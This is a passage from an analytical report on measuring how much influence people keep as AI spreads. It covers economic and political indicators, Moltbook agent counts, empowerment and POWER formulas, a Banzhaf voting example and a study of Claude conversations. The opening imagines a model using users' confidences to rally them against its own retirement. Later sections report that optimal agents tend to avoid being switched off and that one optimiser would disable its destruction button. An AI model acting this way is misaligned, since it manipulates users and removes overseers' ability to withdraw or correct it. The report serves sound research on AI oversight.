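Users organised the campaign for GPT-4o themselves. A model could privately appeal to all of them for help on the same day, using what each had confided in it. Such appeals might work, since chatbots in the persuasion experiments got many more people to sign petitions, mostly people who already agreed. The company would find it harder to distinguish what its users wanted from what the model had persuaded them to want. If the protest resulted from the model's goal of staying in service, the model would have influence over its own future.

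OpenAI could still have switched such a model off, as it did GPT-4o, if its managers were willing to accept the protest. That would be harder with more users. If 20 million people paid $20 a month for a model and would cancel if it were retired, $400 million a month in revenue would be at risk. Those users would also be a sizeable group of voters, and politicians might support them.

Dependence on a model could be an even greater obstacle to withdrawing it than affection for it. GPT-4o's users lost something they valued, but their employers, hospitals and governments carried on as before. If a health service ran its appointments and records on one model, its managers would resist a sudden withdrawal, with good reason, even if nobody liked the model. The developer might have to keep a harmful model running until a replacement was ready, and patients who wanted it gone sooner would have little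 say.

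## How human influence can be measured

To measure human influence, researchers need to find out how far outcomes follow people's wishes, which is harder than counting users, AI agents or lines of code. A count can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how much influence people have, as with OpenAI's count of the people who still chose GPT-4o.

### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

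Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of the three areas in which they expect people to lose influence. Some of these have data already, at least in part:

| Area | Indicator | Data today |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | labour share of national income | yes, over many decades |
| Economy | share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | no general figures |
| Economy | money that AI systems spend without supervision | accounts of single trials, such as Andon Labs' shops |
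| Economy | wealth of industries that rely on AI compared with those that rely on people | rough figures from company accounts |
| Culture | share of widely read or watched content that AI makes | estimates for web text, less on what people actually read |
| Culture | how common and how close people's relationships with AI are | partial, from surveys and chat records |
| State | complexity of laws | yes, anyone can analyse the published text |
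| State | AI's part in lawmaking, courts and security forces | scattered, because governments often need not disclose it |
| State | how well elections and other democratic means change outcomes | some academic studies |

The indicators with the best data tend to reveal the least about human influence. Labour's share of income can fall because of imports or weaker unions as well as AI. The length and complexity of laws is also a weak indicator, because legislators wrote long, complicated laws before they had AI, and a citizen with a good AI assistant may now find such a law easier to understand. Figures on what AI agents spend without a person's approval would be more useful, and banks and card companies could start to collect them by marking those payments.

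Only the last indicator directly compares what people want with what happens. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made such a comparison in 2014, using surveys on nearly 1,800 proposed changes in US policy from 1981 to 2002. After accounting for the wishes of rich people and organised interest groups, they found that the wishes of average citizens made almost no difference to which changes were adopted. Critics replied that rich and average Americans had agreed about most of the proposals, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes counted. Whichever side is right, citizens' influence was limited before AI, so a low figure today would not show that AI had reduced it. Researchers would have to repeat the study over the years to see whether citizens' influence fell.

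### Why AI use alone does not show a loss of influence

In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost any power that matters, and many of them will be glad of the help.

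Suppose two magazines each use AI to write half their articles. At one, the editors choose every subject, send drafts back and drop the ones they dislike. At the other, the editors publish whatever the system produces. The indicator for AI-made content is 50 per cent at both, but only the first magazine's AI-written articles would have been different if its editors had wanted something else.

Krueger therefore suggests combining figures on AI use with other evidence, such as interviews with users. People may have lost power if they say they have, or if they have become worse at predicting what a system will do. For example, an artist who can carry out a particular vision has more power than one who types prompts into an image generator and picks the best result, which is closer to a curator's work. A reader of the post adds that a piano lets a composer write music that would be practically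 impossible to compose by voice alone.

Krueger's most practical suggestion is to test people who approve AI decisions by sending them some that they ought to reject, much like planting unwanted changes in a software team's review queue. Another reader replied that this would miss failures caused by the organisation. An inspector may spot a fault but keep quiet for fear of legal liability, or report it to managers who take months to respond.

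### Moltbook and the number of AI agents

A count of AI agents can also exaggerate AI's influence. Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 and was supposed to be for AI agents only. Within days, agents there appeared to have founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and begun to invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". By 12 February the site had more than 2.6 million registered bots, according to Euronews (2026).

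The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone on the internet. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the 1.5 million agents then registered belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register more agents with a few lines of code. The site also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI system, so people could write posts themselves.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted on their own. The software behind the agents wakes each one at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post on a fairly steady schedule. If a person keeps telling it to post, the gaps between its posts become irregular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of these gaps by their average, and classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

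Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this test, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena, including the religion and the talk of consciousness, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents when Wiz examined it, but Li's two weeks of data contain posts or comments from only 55,932 of them. About 1,510, or roughly one in a thousand registered agents, posted at least five times on a steady schedule. Some of the less active accounts may have been autonomous too.

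Timing is an imperfect test. An owner could tell an agent once to promote a cryptocurrency and then leave it to post every four hours. Its schedule would look autonomous, but it would still be doing what the owner wanted. Li found no link between an account's timing and either promotional language or the owner's profile. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different kinds of human involvement, but it also leaves only one real check on the timing test, a 44-hour site shutdown after which every owner had to log their agents back in. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, which makes sense if the most closely involved owners noticed first.

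An autonomous agent also has no influence if nothing changes in response to it. A study by researchers at two universities, reported by The Decoder, found that upvotes and comments had no measurable effect on how Moltbook's agents behaved. The site did affect public debate, since newspapers around the world wrote about it, but much of that influence belonged to people who got attention by posting as machines. In other settings, counting agents could greatly understate their influence, because a single agent that runs a national payment system would have more influence than a million that post jokes.

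### Empowerment as information

Computer scientists have tried to define power precisely enough to calculate it. The oldest of the measures discussed here is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. As *Empowerment* (2013) explains, it combines how much someone can affect their surroundings with how much of that effect they can perceive. In symbols,

empowerment = max I(*A*; *S*′)

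Here *A* is the person's action and *S*′ is what they later observe, or in some versions the later state of the world. I(*A*; *S*′) is the *mutual information* between them, or how much someone would learn about the result from knowing the action. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. "Max" means the person chooses actions in whatever proportions make the mutual information largest.

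If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results a person can produce and tell apart. A tenant who can set the heating to any of eight temperatures has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the landlord installs an AI thermostat that offers only "warm" and "cool", the tenant has 1 bit. If the thermostat ignores the tenant's choice, every button leads to the same temperature and the tenant has 0 bits. Unreliable controls reduce empowerment too. If the thermostat has two settings but 11 per cent of the time does the opposite of what the tenant chose, the tenant has only about half a bit.

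Empowerment depends on the different effects a person's actions can have, not on the number of actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of someone with 100 actions that all have the same effect, who has zero empowerment. If one action gains a different effect, empowerment rises to 1 bit. The result is 1 bit because the "max" in the formula selects the way of choosing actions that conveys the most information. A person who chose uniformly at random would use the special action so rarely that their actions would carry less than a tenth of a bit.

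Empowerment distinguishes formal from effective control quite well, since a button that does nothing adds no empowerment. But it doesn't account for whether anyone cares about the results. A tenant who can choose among 256 colours for the thermostat's display but cannot change the temperature has 8 bits of empowerment, more than the 3 bits of a tenant who can choose among eight temperatures.

### POWER as the ability to achieve many goals

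Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring goals into the definition. Their measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, is an average of how well someone could do from their present position across many different goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The letter *s* stands for the present situation. A goal gives every situation a score *R*, and *V* is the highest total score the person could collect from now on. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The formula subtracts the present situation's score because the person can no longer affect it. The fraction in front converts the total into a kind of average per step.

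Suppose a goal is equally likely to give each situation any score from 0 to 1. Someone who can never leave one situation has a POWER of 1/2, the average score. Someone who can move at once to either of two situations and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random scores. With eight such situations, POWER is 8/9. Each additional option therefore adds less than the one before, which seems right for most choices in life.

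Turner and colleagues devised the POWER measure to study AI systems. They proved that in many simplified environments, an agent with most goals does best by keeping its options open, for example by avoiding being switched off. The measure can also be applied to people, and a decision that closes off their options usually lowers their POWER.

The result depends heavily on which goals go into the average. Even a dead end gets the highest possible POWER if the only goal considered is to be in that dead end. If the measure used only people's current wishes, a company could raise its customers' measured power by persuading them to want what it already sells, which is the shaping of wants that Lukes described. The counterfactual definition of influence avoids part of the problem by including other things people could plausibly have wanted, but somebody still has to decide what counts as plausible.

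### Options that people do not understand

POWER also assumes that people act perfectly. Krueger objects that someone given a remote control for the universe, but no explanation of the buttons, is not particularly powerful. That person would still score very high on both empowerment and POWER, because in theory they could achieve almost anything. For empowerment, *Active Inference* (2026) likewise distinguishes between the control that is possible in principle, the control someone believes they have, and what they can actually do.

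Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that takes human error into account. For each possible goal *g*, they estimate the probability *C*(*g*) that a person would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. This estimate comes from a model of how people really behave. They then combine the goals:

power = log₂ [sum over all goals of *C*(*g*)²]

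Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, the same as under empowerment. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the squared probabilities sum to 8 × 1/4 = 2, so the person has 1 bit, as much as someone with two certain options. Heitzig and Potham chose to square the probabilities, arguing that reliable options should count for more than uncertain ones.

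This measure can fall as a menu grows. Suppose someone wants one item from a menu of *k* options and picks the right one with probability 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + *k* − 1), a standard way to model a person who makes mistakes:

| Options | Chance of getting what one wants | Empowerment, in bits | Goal-based power, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 28% | 4.3 | 0.6 |
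| 100 | 7% | 6.6 | −1.1 |

An AI system that tried to maximise empowerment would offer as many options as it could, but one that used the goal-based measure would offer only about six. The negative figure means the person has less power than someone who could be sure of achieving a single goal.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that high goal-based power guarantees a minimum level of empowerment, because people who can reliably achieve many different goals must be taking actions that carry a good deal of information. High empowerment does not guarantee goal-based power, however. If someone rewired a remote control so that every button did the job of the next one, an observer could still work out from the result which button the user pressed, so no information would be lost,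 but the user would not get what they asked for. In simulations of random environments, the two scores were correlated, but the same situation scored highest on both only about half the time.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also describe a way to monitor an AI service by using its records to compare how often users achieve their goals with how often they would do so by chance. If a tenant's flat reaches the chosen temperature on 70 per cent of evenings, but would match a randomly chosen setting on 65 per cent, the tenant has little influence over the heating. Finding out what users wanted is difficult, because records usually contain only what they asked for.

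All of these measures require a list of possible situations and what people can do in each. An engineer can write such a list for a thermostat or a video game, but not for a national economy. Krueger points out that the measures are also risky to use as targets for an AI system. Heitzig and Potham found that a system built to maximise their own measure would usually let people pause it but would probably disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. Someone who thinks people should always be able to remove an AI system would not accept this as preserving human power.

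### A voting example

Influence is easier to calculate where formal rules turn people's wishes into a decision. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a measure of a voter's influence when votes have unequal weight. It is the number of ways the other voters could vote in which that voter's choice would change the result.

Suppose a company has 100 votes. An AI-managed fund holds 40, six people hold 10 each, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The six people can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If at most one of them votes yes, the proposal fails even with the fund's support, because it gets no more than 40 + 10 = 50 votes. If all six vote yes, it passes without the fund. The fund decides the result if two, three, four or five people vote yes, which happens in 15 + 20 + 15 + 6 = 56 of the 64 combinations.

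Each of the six people decides the result only if the other votes in favour add up to exactly 50. This happens if the fund and exactly one of the other five people vote yes (5 combinations), or if the fund votes no and all five vote yes (1 combination). Each person is therefore decisive in 6 of 64 combinations.

We get each voter's share of the index by dividing by the total, 56 + 6 × 6 = 92. The fund has 40 per cent of the votes but 56 ÷ 92, or about 61 per cent, of the index. Each person has 10 per cent of the votes and about 6.5 per cent of the index.

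The rules affect this as much as the number of votes does. If a proposal needed 61 votes instead of 51, the fund would be decisive in 42 combinations and each person in 10, and the fund's share would fall to about 41 per cent. In Banzhaf's own, more extreme example, the board of Nassau County, New York, had six votes with weights of 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, and a majority was 58. Any two of the three largest could pass a proposal, and nothing could pass without two of them, so the other three votes never made a difference.

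The index assumes that everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way. If the six people agreed to vote together, their 60 votes would settle every question and the fund would have no influence. The index also can't show whose wishes the fund's votes follow. If the fund's investors can instruct the AI system, its 61 per cent of the influence belongs to them. If the system votes as it was trained to and nobody checks its votes, that influence may belong to the developer or to nobody.

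### Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude

Most interactions with AI have no voting rules, so researchers have to look for signs of lost influence in what people write. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call someone *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Since one conversation seldom reveals a person's true values, they mostly measured the potential for this to happen. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in three categories. Anthropic gives approximate rates for each:

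| Category | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | the user hands moral judgement over to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest share of any topic, and less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some people asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner at every step and sent its words unchanged. In most cases, people asked for a verdict or a script, and Claude supplied one without having pushed them to ask.

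The study also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and, often, acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, they appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message they regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell it.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the people who rate conversations may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may send ratings to complain, leaving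 personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed high where users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because the users still held those beliefs. Thumbs-up ratings are therefore a bad measure of whether people remain in control, and training on them could make the problem worse. However, when the researchers tested one of Anthropic's models for scoring answers during training, its scores neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

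The figures come from one company's product, and the company's own model rated the conversations. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" rating would count as agreeing with a "severe" one. The researchers saw each conversation separately and could not follow a user over time.

The study's definition of empowerment also limits what it can show about influence. Sharma and colleagues accept that a prisoner can be situationally empowered, as long as the prisoner understands the situation and acts on their own values, but such a person may have almost no influence outside the cell. The study therefore measures one way people might lose control of their own choices, rather than their influence over society. To connect the two, researchers could send Claude the same dilemma from people with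 different values and see whether its advice differed. If everyone got the same script, the messages they sent would no longer depend on their values.

### People's own sense of influence

Asking people directly also has problems. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The researchers, several of whom work for Google, collected diaries, held interviews and watched people at home and at work between April and June 2025.

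Most participants felt that AI had made them more capable. One credited it with better pay and more respect from colleagues, while another used it to learn enough about autism to judge their child's specialists. Participants reported fewer gains in dealing with or changing large institutions than in getting tasks done, thinking clearly or handling emotions. Many also felt powerless over what AI would do to society, including a German actor who said, "I can't stop it."

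These answers are compatible with the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, because people could gain control over their own days while losing influence over the institutions around them. They also show that a single question such as "Do you feel more powerful?" could be misleading. Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable may not bring material or lasting gain. The people with the least stable lives reported the largest gains, but the study did not test what they could do without the chatbot.

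### Why there is no common unit

A person's resource, institutional and discursive power cannot be added together because they have no natural unit in common. Researchers can measure resource power in money, such as a shop agent's $100,000 budget; institutional power by how often someone's decision changes a result, such as a 9 per cent chance of deciding a vote; and discursive power by how far opinions move, such as a 10-point change.

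Money only partly works as a common unit for measuring influence over the economy, institutions and public discourse. People can use it to buy influence over the last two, and persuasion experiments have produced estimates of what it costs to win a vote. But each estimate applies to one issue, one method and one group of voters, and the cost changes when an opponent starts spending too. Some kinds of influence, such as a judge's ruling, can't legitimately be bought.

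Measuring influence in bits would not solve the problem either, because bits reflect how many outcomes a person can choose between, not how much is at stake. Choosing one of eight colours for a town hall's front door counts as 3 bits of influence, while deciding whether to build a dam that would flood the town counts as at most 1.

A single index of human influence would depend on the weights a researcher chose for each form of power, such as a third each. People who disagreed about the weights could also disagree about whether influence had risen or fallen. The forms also overlap, so an index might count the same influence, such as a newspaper owner's, three times.

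### Four points for comparing cases

A more modest method is to compare cases on four separate points and leave each in its own terms:

| Point | Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | How much does the outcome now differ from what people would have chosen? | prices, opinions or decisions with and without the AI system |
| People affected | How many lost influence, and how many live with the result? | records of staff, customers, claimants or voters |
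| Effective control | Whose wishes would change the outcome now? | changing one party's instructions and watching the result |
| Reversibility | Could people take the decision back, how soon and at what cost? | past withdrawals and trial periods without the system |

Suppose an AI system takes over most of the work of a parole board that decides 200 cases a year. Each decision could keep someone in prison for several more years. Only the five board members lose influence, but the decisions affect 200 prisoners and their families. If the members still sign every decision but never reject the system's recommendation, effective control has probably passed to whoever set up the system. The board could take the work back within weeks if its members still knew how to assess a case.

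Now suppose that a popular chatbot moves ten million people's views on parole by one point on a 100-point scale. Once someone discovered the slant, the chatbot's developer could remove it in a day, but the public could not remove it without the developer. Multiplying the size of the effect by the number of people would not show which case was worse, because years in prison and points of opinion are different things. It would also hide the most useful information, that the first case calls for better checks on a board and the second for outside tests of a chatbot.

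An AI system may have a large effect that people can easily undo, or a small one that soon becomes permanent, so it helps to judge reversibility separately from present influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic way to restore it. A low score for influence at one moment doesn't show whether people could regain it later. A hospital or software team can help test this by working without the system for a trial period.
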